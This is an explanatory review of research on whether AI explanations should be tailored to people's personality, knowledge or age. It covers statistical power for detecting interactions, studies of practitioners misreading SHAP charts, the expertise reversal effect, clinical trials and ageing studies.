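Showing people different explanations would solve only part of the problem, because interactions are usually much harder to detect than average effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and, in more detail, in a 2023 post with nearly the same title.

Suppose half the people in an experiment see explanation A and half see explanation B, with equal numbers of younger and older people in each half. To find which explanation works better on average, a researcher subtracts one half's average score from the other's. To find whether age changes the answer, the researcher calculates B's advantage over A among younger people and among older people, then subtracts one advantage from the other. This second calculation uses four averages instead of two, and each average comes from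 half as many people.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group, then:

Standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The chance error is therefore twice as large for the interaction. Gelman also assumes that a typical interaction is half the size of the average effect. The ratio of effect to chance error is then a quarter as large for the interaction. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction equally reliably.

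The test scores in the comment-moderation study had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, judging by its regression results. If the researchers had compared two explanations among their 149 participants, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 1.2 points. If one explanation's advantage over the other differed by half that much, 0.6 points, between younger and older people, they would have had only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. They would have needed about 2,400 people to raise that chance to 80%.

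Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they detect. When the chance of detection is 10%, only unusually large estimates reach significance, and Gelman calculates that these are on average more than three times the true effect. The tutoring study by Conati and colleagues had 41 students, so an interaction had to account for about 10% of the otherwise unexplained variation in learning to be significant. The one they found for conscientiousness accounted for 11%, but if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than that.

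The figure of 16 depends on assuming that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. The table's first three rows are Gelman's examples. The last applies the same formula to a crossover, in which each group does better with a different explanation.

| B's advantage for younger people | B's advantage for older people | Average effect | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction, compared with the average effect |
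|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same number |
| 30 | −10 | 10 | 40 | A quarter as many |

*Interaction analyses* (2019), a guide to choosing sample sizes, recommends what sounds like a more lenient rule, with four times the sample for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 times for one a quarter of the size. Much of the disagreement is about units, because an interaction that is half the size of the main effect when both are measured as differences in scores is only a quarter of the size when the researcher codes each variable as −1 and +1.

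Tailoring helps only in the last row of the table, which shows a large crossover, the easiest kind of interaction to detect. A study of 149 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 2.5 points on the 15-point test. With two equal groups, tailoring to a crossover of that size would raise the average score by at most about 0.6 points compared with giving everyone the better single version. Tailoring to a crossover too small for such a study to detect would usually raise the average even less.

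This supports a shared explanation better than the null results do. Neither of these studies compared good explanations across different kinds of people. If researchers did so in a sample of a few hundred and found no crossover, designers could reasonably stop looking for one.

### The practical case for improving one explanation

Tailoring explanations also takes time and effort. Nimmo and colleagues doubt that people will fill in a long questionnaire before using an AI system, and they think building user profiles is worthwhile only for systems that people use repeatedly. In 2024, they wrote that very few explanation systems for the public were used repeatedly. This objection is weaker now. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 95% of the people who took part in August 2026 said they used AI at least weekly, though online research participants are probably keener on technology than most people.

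In the same experiment, a language model added text to each chart explaining what the AI was for, how to read the chart, and what it meant in the case at hand. This raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers didn't have to classify participants to achieve it. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios, ranging from 0.19 points for a system that predicted people's jobs to 0.53 for one that detected faulty circuit boards.

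Those are ratings, however, so the text may have made people feel better informed without teaching them much. Perceived understanding rose more among people who rarely used explanation tools than among frequent users, perhaps because the frequent users already knew how to read the charts.

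## The view that what people already know matters most

If frequent users of explanation tools gain less from extra text because they can already read the charts, designers could ignore personality and ask only what people know. Supporters of this third view would fit explanations to a person's knowledge and role. They argue that an explanation teaches people something only if it contains information they lack and can understand, and both conditions depend directly on what they already know. Any effect of conscientiousness or openness on learning is much less direct.

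Knowledge is also easier for a designer to work with. A hospital already knows which of its staff are trainees, but it would have to test them to learn about their personalities. A designer can sometimes teach people the background they lack instead of writing another version of the explanation.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) models this idea as two overlapping circles, one for what the person knows and believes and one for what is stored in the AI. The overlap is their common ground. An AI may reach an output using some facts from the overlap and some that the person doesn't know or doesn't accept, and it makes sense for an explanation to concentrate on the second kind. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of a short credit history and a missed payment. The loan officer knows that short histories count against applicants but hasn't noticed the missed payment, so the officer's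 explanation should focus on the payment. The applicant remembers the missed payment but doesn't know that the length of her history matters, so her explanation should focus on that.

The difficulty is finding out what each person knows. In the model, a person and an AI can both know something without either having a record that the other knows it.

People also need explanations for different purposes. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, treats the purpose of an explanation as more fundamental than the kind of person who receives it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, contrast the passengers of a self-driving car with its engineers, and complain that developers tend to design explanations as if users were like themselves. However, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, found that professional data scientists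 tailored their explanations to their audience when explaining a model in person, and often had to trade simplicity against completeness.

Nimmo and colleagues accept that people in different roles may need different explanations. The remaining dispute with them is whether differences in knowledge among members of the public, or among people in the same job, also call for different explanations. The answer could depend on whether the knowledge is about machine learning or about the work the model is used for. An experienced loan officer, for example, may know nothing about how the bank's model was built, while the engineer who built it may never have approved a loan.

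### Knowledge of AI: three robots and a river of lava

Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 53 online workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. The students had recently sat exams on the method that controlled the robots in the study. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.7 and the online workers 0.9.

Everyone imagined being stranded on another planet while three robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they explained them:

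- one gave reasons in ordinary sentences
- one announced each move, for example that it would go right, without a reason
- one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how well each possible move would turn out. They showed which move the robot rated highest but not why. Participants watched each robot succeed once and fail once, then ranked the three on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each, and their willingness to give each a second chance.

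Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons at or near the top, and their rankings of it did not differ reliably. They disagreed about the other two. The online workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice the students', while the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about 2.2 times the online workers'. These differences are sizeable, since doubling the odds turns a one-in-three chance into an even one. The largest difference was for understandability, where the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were almost nine times the online workers'.

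A designer choosing among these three explanations would still have no reason to tailor them to each group, because the sentences with reasons suited the students best and suited the online workers at least as well as the other two did. The groups differed only in which of the two weaker explanations was worse for them.

More worrying, both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the announcing robot, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers came from a sound calculation and that they could use them to find faults. Only a small minority worked out that the robot simply chose the move with the highest number. Some of the online workers also thought the robot was intelligent, but because they could not follow it. Knowing more about AI did not prevent this faith in numbers, and Ehsan and colleagues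 think the students were, if anything, more prone to it.

The study compared participants' perceptions but did not test what they learned. The groups also differed in more than AI knowledge, since one came from a single university and the other from an online labour market. Third-year students are also not yet engineers, and people who build models for a living might be expected to read explanations more critically.

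### Data scientists misread their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and researchers at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes from American census data, along with one of two explanation tools. Some participants had SHAP charts, and others had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves are the explanation.

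The researchers planted or identified six problems of the kind data scientists face at work. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if somebody had filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One participant said the reason for the effect was unclear, but it made sense because the chart plainly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

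A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools and gave similar results. The charts that explained single predictions had an axis showing each feature's score. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what that axis meant, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's prediction. Kaur and colleagues showed some participants charts with the labels swapped so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but considered it about as ready for use.

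Among these professionals, those who had used machine learning for longer, and who used it more in their daily work, answered more questions about the charts correctly. They were also more cautious about putting the model to use. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and experience and the other background measures together explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people who know more about AI read explanations better.

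Participants read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort. Nobody tested whether that advantage depended on experience, so the results don't show that inexperienced people need a different chart from experienced people. If the advantage was similar for everyone, the remedy would be to give everyone the curves.

Later work casts some doubt on the benefit of experience. For *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Practitioners with static explanation charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without any explanation tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that people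 settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a tidy chart supplies one quickly. In exploratory analyses, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not prevent this, so practitioners may not read a chart carefully even when they know how.

### Novices who study the charts and experts who skim them

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists exploring the Titanic data with SHAP, then asked them ten multiple-choice questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in three, so it isn't evidence that novices understand more. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts in AI reliably get more from AI explanations.

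Novices read the tutorial closely, went back to the same charts several times and treated SHAP as a reliable guide to the model. Experts looked at one chart of each type, skimmed the rest and tested their own ideas by writing code. They were sceptical of SHAP, and several wrongly blamed it for faults in the data or the model. Novices therefore risked relying on the explanations too much, while experts risked using them too little.

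Experts preferred dense displays, such as tables of counterfactuals and plots relating several variables, because they could draw their own conclusions from them. Novices disliked these displays and preferred simple bar charts, which some experts dismissed as too simplistic. Tailoring would be justified if each group learned more from the displays it preferred, but all the participants had access to all the charts, so nobody knows whether the novices would have learned less from the dense ones. The novices misread the dense charts early on, but became more accurate with practice.

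### A test of AI literacy as a moderator

AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems are built and behave. If it moderates the effect of explanations, the same explanation should help people with more AI literacy more. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, tested this by surveying 342 AI users in South Korea, mostly students and people early in their careers. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated the quality of its explanations, their understanding of the system, and their general knowledge of AI.

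People who rated their system's explanations more highly also tended to say they understood the system better, and this link was stronger among people with higher AI literacy (standardised interaction coefficient 0.192, 95% confidence interval 0.119 to 0.268). An increase of one standard deviation in rated explanation quality was associated with an increase in perceived understanding of 0.16 standard deviations among people one standard deviation below average in AI literacy, and 0.54 among people one standard deviation above average. AI literacy on its own had no clear link to perceived understanding.

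Rehman describes these only as associations between perceptions. The researcher did not show participants a particular explanation, so people who gave different ratings may have been thinking of different systems. Participants also took no test, so the result concerns only perceived understanding. The slope is positive for both groups, so if explanations do have these effects, a good one would help both, as in the invented experiment where experts gained more than novices from the same chart. That would be a reason to teach people about AI, or to add background to the explanation, before writing separate versions.

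Self-rated AI literacy is an unreliable measure. Naqvi and colleagues tried a self-rating scale during recruitment and dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly. They also used an objective test, and their first round of recruitment, on public forums, produced 400 people with high scores. In interviews, however, most of them knew much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. A company that used an online quiz to decide which explanation to show each customer could well have the same problem.

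Studies that measured AI knowledge with a test have produced modest findings. Khadar and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI had slightly more confidence in it, but the result doesn't show how well they understood it. No study here has given two different explanations to people with high and low AI literacy test scores and then tested what they learned.

### Knowledge of the subject and the expertise reversal effect

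The case for tailoring to knowledge of the subject is stronger, because it rests on decades of experiments in education. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject. For example, a beginner in algebra may learn more by studying worked solutions than by trying to solve the problems, while a more advanced student may learn more by solving them. In the terms used for the invented loan experiment, this is a crossover.

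The usual explanation concerns the limits of working memory. Somebody who knows a subject has organised knowledge about it in long-term memory, which psychologists call schemas. A schema lets a person treat many details as one familiar thing, so it takes up little room in working memory. The effect then arises as follows:

1. A novice has no schema for the problem and has to hold each detail separately, which soon fills working memory.
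2. Guidance supplies the missing organisation, so the novice has capacity left over for learning.
3. An expert already has the organisation. Guidance repeats it, perhaps in a different order or different words.
4. The expert must either ignore the guidance, which is hard when it sits in the middle of the material, or match it against what they know. Matching uses capacity that they could have spent on something new.

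A bank might add three paragraphs to every AI recommendation to explain why short credit histories predict missed payments. A new loan officer would need them to understand the chart. An officer with 20 years' experience would already know this, but would still have to read the paragraphs in case they contained something unexpected, and might overlook the one unusual fact about the applicant.

Motivation may contribute too. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, extra support can make a novice feel more competent but an expert feel less free to work in their own way. An expert may stop reading because they resent being told the obvious, which has nothing to do with working memory.

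The same article describes the newest meta-analysis of the effect, *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025), by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. It pools 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners, or about 100 per study. A single study of that size could detect only a large interaction, so the main support for the effect is that it recurs across many experiments. No personality trait has nearly as much evidence to support tailoring AI explanations to it.

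According to *Expertise reversal effect*, an encyclopedia article, the main recommendation from this research is to adjust teaching as people learn more about a subject. Applied to AI, this would mean giving the same person long explanations at first and shorter ones later. The system could decide when to shorten them by counting how many cases the person has handled.

The effect may not carry over to AI explanations, because they describe the behaviour of a system that may be wrong, whereas teachers' guidance is meant to teach a subject and is normally correct. An expert in lending who skips an explanation because the reasons seem obvious may miss a case in which the model used a bad reason. Experiments with AI are therefore needed to test whether knowledge of a subject changes what people learn from explanations of the system.

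### The same app with familiar and unfamiliar labels

Differences between experts and novices are hard to attribute to knowledge alone, because experts are usually also older, better paid and more confident. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, avoided this problem by varying how familiar the task was instead of comparing experts with novices. Some participants used an app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five facts such as weight, units drunk and whether the person had eaten. Others used an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. Both apps used the same numbers and logic, but the second had technical labels, such as an occupational exposure limit in place of body weight.

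In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation. Half the explanations were counterfactual (e.g. the person would have been over the limit on an empty stomach), and half were causal (e.g. the person was under the limit because of a full stomach). Participants then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases without explanations. They got 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. They also rated the alcohol app's explanations as more helpful.

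People know roughly how alcohol works, so they could have predicted many of the alcohol app's decisions without learning anything from it. The earlier results therefore don't show that people learn more from explanations when they know the subject. In a third experiment, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that the app cleared people who were over the limit and failed those who were under it. Participants matched the alcohol app in only 42% of cases and the chemical app in 52%. Those who used the alcohol app relied on their own knowledge, even though they had just seen the app contradict it 16 times. They were also more confident in their answers than people who had used the chemical app.

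Putting the two experiments together allows a rough estimate of how much people learned from the app itself. Suppose that learning raises agreement with the app by the same amount whether it is right or wrong, and that prior beliefs raise agreement with the correct app as much as they lower it with the reversed one. Averaging the two experiments then cancels out the beliefs:

Alcohol: (66 + 42)/2 = 54%

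Chemicals: (56 + 52)/2 = 54%

In both subjects, agreement was four points above guessing. The other 12 points in the alcohol task came from what people already believed. The two four-point figures match exactly partly by chance, because the experiments used different participants and people may learn less from an app they think is broken. In a second pair of experiments, participants decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and the averages were 53% and 55%. On these figures, knowing the subject made people better at judging the cases but no better at learning how the app behaved.

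These experiments also test tailoring directly, because they crossed two kinds of explanation with two levels of familiarity. The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations did not clearly depend on familiarity in any of the four, whether the measure was helpfulness, accuracy or confidence. Accuracy differed between the explanations only when people made their own decisions about a correct app. Counterfactuals did better overall, but causal explanations helped more when the app's verdict was bad news. The decision mattered more than the person, as it did for loan refusals in Ahn and Alikhani's rankings. But both kinds of explanation were one sentence long, so neither offered the heavy guidance that is supposed to hinder experts.

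Subject knowledge clearly protected people from a faulty system. They rated the reversed explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, where a false reason looked as plausible as a true one.

### Clinicians with more and less experience

Medicine should be a good place to look for an effect of expertise, because clinicians vary widely in experience and hospitals record it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. The participants' experience ranged from under two years to more than ten. Each judged 65 images alone, then 65 with an AI's estimate, then 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the AI's training data. In effect, the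 reason given for an estimate of about 30 weeks would be that the foetus looked like an earlier one of that age.

| Stage | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 |
| With the AI's estimate | 15.7 |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 |

The AI's estimate clearly helped. The further 1.4-day improvement with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6), and since the explanations always came last, practice might account for some of the improvement. The effect of explanations also varied widely, with some clinicians becoming more accurate and others less. One clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%.

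Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit from the explanations. The only good predictor was whether clinicians said afterwards that the explanations had helped, which had a correlation of −0.74 with the change in their error. The clinicians seem to have known whether the explanations were working for them, but a designer can't use that knowledge before showing the explanations.

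With ten participants, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed even a substantial effect of experience. The participants also weren't experts in the task itself. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by taking measurements, not by eye, so even ten years in the job may have given them little of the relevant knowledge.

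Lower error also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. The AI alone was off by an average of 9.4 days, so an explanation could have looked like an improvement just by persuading doubtful clinicians to copy the AI more often. Some participants may have copied it less because the explanations didn't resemble their own way of judging an image, as Yang and colleagues' theory would suggest. Several found the explanations confusing, and one lost interest in the AI's estimates.

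Other clinical research is mixed. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which clinicians varied greatly in how they responded to AI predictions, and years of experience did not clearly predict who would respond well. They also cite work by Gaube and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which explanations could help people who weren't experts in the task, while experts did not improve significantly. The second result partly fits the expertise reversal effect, but the difference between the two groups' gains may be due to chance, and the result does not show that explanations hindered the experts.

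*Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, reports that trainees and non-specialists often gain more from AI assistance than specialists do. It adds that the same tool might be vital in an emergency department at night and add little in a specialist radiology unit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, examined 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. These included reports of better performance at several levels of expertise, but also a few of overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

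Both reviews are mainly about the effect of AI help, and only partly about the effect of explaining the AI's output. Less experienced clinicians have more room to improve, so almost any accurate advice will help them more. A specialist who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, while a trainee who is right 70% of the time can gain up to 30. None of these clinical studies reports whether trainees and specialists do best with different explanations.

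### Where the three views disagree

The evidence for tailoring to knowledge is therefore strong in classrooms and mostly indirect for AI. Supporters of the three views still disagree on several points that experiments could settle:

- **Lasting characteristics.** Conati and colleagues expect abilities and personality to change which explanation works best. Supporters of a shared explanation, and those who would tailor only to knowledge, expect such crossovers to be rare or too small to be worth designing for.
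- **Knowledge within one audience.** The dispute is over whether novices and experienced people who use the same system for the same purpose need different versions.
- **What to do about low scores.** When a group understands an explanation poorly, designers could write that group its own version, improve the version everyone sees, or teach the background that the group lacks.
- **How to sort people.** Tailoring to personality requires questionnaires or guesses from behaviour. Tailoring to knowledge requires a test, or a job title that may be a poor guide to what somebody knows. A shared explanation requires neither.
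- **Change over time.** If knowledge matters most, guidance should shrink as a person gains experience with a system. If stable traits matter most, much of the tailoring should stay in place however long the person has used it.

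## Age

Vocabulary and general knowledge hold steady or grow through most of adult life, while processing speed and working memory decline. *Deficits in Category Learning in Older Adults* (Badham, Sanborn and Maylor, 2017) compared 48 students aged 18 to 21 with 48 healthy people aged 60 to 87 and found this pattern. The students averaged 75 on a timed test of matching symbols to digits, and the older group averaged 52, a gap of more than two standard deviations. On a vocabulary test, the older group averaged 24 and the students 17.

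Understanding an explanation in ordinary sentences depends mostly on vocabulary and knowledge, while readers of a chart with ten bars must hold several values in mind at once. Older people might therefore do well with written explanations and badly with such charts. Much of the detailed evidence on age comes from experiments without AI, in which people learn from repeated cases.

### Learning what prevents an outcome

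In one experiment from *The role of contingency and contiguity*, Mutter, DeCaro and Plumlee (2009) asked 48 students and 48 people with an average age of about 70 to work out whether pressing the space bar made a triangle flash. After each 60-round problem, participants rated the effect of pressing from −100 (always prevents the flash) to +100 (always causes it).

In one problem, the triangle flashed in 87.5% of the rounds when people pressed and 12.5% of the rounds when they didn't, a difference (ΔP) of 0.75. Older people rated this link about as strongly as the students did. Another problem swapped the two percentages, so pressing usually prevented the flash and ΔP was −0.75. The students noticed this prevention much more clearly than the older people did. When the flash came one second after the choice, age accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings. With a four-second delay, the students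 no longer did better.

More time to respond didn't help older people, and neither did an almost immediate flash, which the researchers tried with 12 more people. To learn that something prevents an outcome, a person has to take account of events that don't happen. Mutter and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to bring these missing events to mind.

Older people may still act on a contingency that they describe wrongly. O'Callaghan, Vaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, gave 15 younger and 15 older adults a similar task in which pressing sometimes earned 25 pence and sometimes prevented a payment. Both groups pressed less when it cost them money. But the older group rated the negative contingencies in the wrong order, giving higher scores when pressing strongly prevented payment (ΔP = −0.6)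 than when it did so weakly (−0.3). The groups were small, but another 17 older people also misjudged the negative contingencies.

If the same is true of AI, an older user could learn to work well with a system but do badly on a questionnaire about it. Researchers who test understanding only with questions could then overstate the effect of age.

Older people don't seem to have trouble finding the important information. In Mutter, Holder and colleagues' *Aging and the Role of Attention in Associative Learning* (2018), older people predicted outcomes less accurately than students but learned just as well which cues to pay attention to. In one experiment, 27 younger and 27 older adults alternated between predicting categories and spotting a dot on the screen. Both groups spotted the dot faster when a cue that had been useful for prediction pointed to its position. So a chart that only highlights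 the important features may give older people help they don't need.

The same paper describes earlier work by Mutter's group in which older people's estimates were least accurate when the evidence contradicted their expectations. Older people could therefore find it especially hard to learn about an AI that makes decisions for surprising reasons.

### Learning how features combine

Badham and colleagues studied learning by trial and error. Participants sorted eight shapes into two groups, with up to 96 rounds per rule. The shapes were large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. Under the simplest rule, only one feature mattered, and the students soon got nearly everything right. The table shows average accuracy for the harder rules, where guessing would give 50%.

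| Shapes that belonged in the first group | Students | Older group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black triangles and white squares | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| Mostly black shapes, with an exception | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| Shapes with at least two of three features (large, black, triangular) | 72% | 62% | 10 |

The older group did worse with every rule, but the gap was widest for the rule "black triangles and white squares". Colour alone doesn't help with that rule, because black triangles fit it but black squares don't. Older people found the "two of three features" rule easier, although formal measures rate it as more complex, so complexity in general doesn't explain their difficulty. Badham and colleagues fitted a computer model to the answers, and the fit was best when they assumed that older people sorted the shapes into fewer, coarser clusters in memory.

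Older people find it harder to remember which things went together than to remember each thing separately, according to research reviewed in *Are There Age-Related Differences in the Ability to Learn Configural Responses?* *A case for characterizing declarative memory commission errors in healthy aging* reports that they also accept wrong pairings, perhaps more often than they miss right ones.

### Which AI explanations should be harder

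These findings suggest that older people will have more trouble with some AI explanations than with others. Suppose a bank's model treats a large loan as a good sign for homeowners and a bad sign for renters. A feature-importance chart would show loan size counting in favour of one applicant and against another, and the reader would have to work out that home ownership makes the difference. Older readers will probably find this harder than younger readers, as they did with the black triangles and white squares. The bank could instead state in a sentence that the effect of loan size depends on home ownership.

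Explanations that require people to remember past cases should also be harder. Many students in the *CoAX* study predicted the AI's decisions by recalling a similar case, so they had to remember which values went with which decision. Showing the earlier case beside the new one would remove most of the need to remember it.

The difficulty with prevention may matter less for loans, because approvals and refusals are both visible events. A bank can say that a guarantor makes approval more likely rather than refusal less likely. The difficulty could matter more for a fraud alarm that stays silent when a customer has used a shop before. If the app explains only the alarms it raises, customers have to work out for themselves what prevents an alarm.

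Older people might learn less from counterfactual explanations, because they seem to find it harder to think about things that didn't happen. But these explanations describe the alternative, so the reader doesn't have to come up with it unaided, which might offset the difficulty.

All these predictions are uncertain because the laboratory participants had to discover the rules without any explanation. A good explanation might narrow the gap between age groups by supplying what older learners miss, while a complicated one might widen it by giving them more to hold in working memory. Finding out which happens will require experiments that give AI explanations to people of different ages.

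### Direct tests with AI explanations

The clearest direct result comes from the comment-moderation experiment by Nimmo and colleagues, in which older participants had lower test scores. It is weak evidence about old age, because participants were 18 to 67 years old, with a median age of 36 and a standard deviation of 11.5 years, so probably only a handful were over 60. The older groups in the experiments with shapes and flashing triangles were, on average, older than the oldest person in this sample. The age effect mostly reflects differences among people in their twenties to fifties, and nobody knows whether scores keep falling at the same rate up to age 75.

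Slower processing might be one cause of older participants' lower scores, because the task had a time limit. Lack of effort is a less likely cause, since they engaged with the task about as much as younger participants did.

Khadar and colleagues later reported this result the wrong way round. In their review of earlier research, they write that older people, "though not elderly", are more inclined to review AI explanations appropriately and understand them, citing Nimmo and colleagues and one other study. But in the regression by Nimmo and colleagues, understanding fell with age.

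Most studies of the general public include too few older people to correct such errors. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people understand feature-importance explanations, had 316 participants, but only 25 were 60 or over. With those numbers, a difference in average scores between older and younger people would have to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they split the sample between two explanations, the benefit of one over the other would have to differ between age groups by about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

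### A voice assistant that explains its reminders

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, avoided this shortage by recruiting only older people. Their 140 American participants had an average age of 66. They watched illustrated scenes in which Robin, a voice assistant based on a large language model, gave a reminder or warning to an older person living alone and then explained why. The researchers varied three things:

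- **The situation.** Robin gave either a routine reminder, such as to take out the rubbish, or an emergency alert, such as a warning of fire.
- **The evidence.** Robin referred either to earlier conversations with the user or to current readings from sensors in the home.
- **The personality.** Robin was warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved. Each participant heard only one of these, and all four versions gave the same facts.

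When the rubbish bin was full, for example, the warm Robin mentioned the sensor readings and added, "I thought a reminder while you are nearby might be helpful." The blunt Robin gave the same readings and said, "Take it out now."

Participants rated the warm Robin above the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust, satisfaction with the explanations and willingness to use the assistant. They did not rate it as more intelligent. The study had no neutral version, so these results may reflect dislike of bluntness more than liking for warmth. Several people who heard the blunt Robin called it rude or condescending.

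The source of the evidence made no clear difference in routine reminders, but in emergencies people preferred sensor readings on six of the seven measures. With sensor readings, their satisfaction with the explanations was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and their willingness to use the assistant was 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale. Some participants said they liked being able to check the evidence, though others worried about being monitored.

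Switching the evidence from past conversations to sensor readings raised trust in the reserved Robin by 0.31 points out of five but barely changed trust in the outgoing one. No combination of evidence and personality was best in every situation.

Like the rankings of explanations for loan refusals, these results support fitting explanations to the situation. An assistant that detects a fire can cite its sensors without any information about the user. The experiment gives less support for tailoring explanations to age because it had no younger group. Younger people may also dislike rudeness and prefer current evidence in an emergency.

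Mathur and colleagues measured participants' satisfaction, which includes how well people feel they understand the system, but did not test what they understood. Warm wording raised participants' trust in the assistant, Robin, without telling them anything more about it. Participants judged illustrated scenes rather than living with the assistant, and 84% already had more than a little experience of voice assistants. Older people who rarely use such technology might react differently.

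Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, use an invented example to show how an accurate explanation could fail such a user. A health app tells Margaret, who is 72, that it has noticed something she should discuss with her doctor. She asks what worried it. The app replies with her average blood pressure, the number of days she reported fatigue, and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads this twice, puts the phone down, and never raises the matter with her doctor. Mathur and Desai propose giving the information in stages and inviting questions. That seems sensible, but the same reply might well confuse a busy 35-year-old. If so, the app should give everybody a better explanation.

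### Mild cognitive impairment and childhood

Studies of healthy ageing don't show what people with mild cognitive impairment need. People with this condition have more trouble with memory or thinking than is normal for their age but can still manage most daily activities. Researchers often exclude them to isolate the effects of normal ageing. O'Callaghan and colleagues turned away volunteers with a history of cognitive decline, and Mutter and Holder's team screened older volunteers for dementia by telephone.

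A person with a memory impairment may forget an explanation before the next decision. An assistant that repeats its reason with each reminder could therefore work better than one that explains itself thoroughly on the first day. This is a reasonable guess based on the nature of the condition, and designers would need to test it with these users.

Children differ from adults in some of the same ways as older people do. According to research reviewed in *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children*, they learn single-feature rules about as well as adults but do worse when a rule involves several features. Children aged 8 to 12 also tended to keep using an irrelevant feature that adults learned to ignore. But *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* notes that children can be more accurate than adults at working out an unusual causal principle, because they are readier to consider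 unlikely possibilities. None of this research involved AI explanations, but it suggests giving children one reason at a time and leaves open the possibility that they would learn how an unusual AI behaves faster than adults would.

### Age and the things that come with it

When older people learn less from an explanation, the cause may be their schooling, their generation or their experience with technology. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows how hard these causes are to separate. It found a correlation of −0.48 between age and how well people understood predictions explained by LIME. Being male and having a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics correlated about as strongly with better understanding.

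Suppose that older participants were less likely to have a technical background, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two. Comparing people with the same background would then weaken the link between age and understanding considerably:

(−0.476 − 0.479 × (−0.5)) / √((1 − 0.479²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = −0.31

Taking gender into account might weaken it further. The analysis by Nimmo and colleagues did not include education or general familiarity with computers.

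Differences in schooling and familiarity with computers are less of a problem in the laboratory experiments. The older people in the studies by Badham and by Mutter, DeCaro and Plumlee had about a year more education than the students, so lack of schooling is an unlikely explanation, although the students hadn't finished theirs. Unfamiliarity with computers can't easily explain the results either, because older people used the same keyboard and screen to judge positive and negative contingencies and had clear trouble only with the negative ones.

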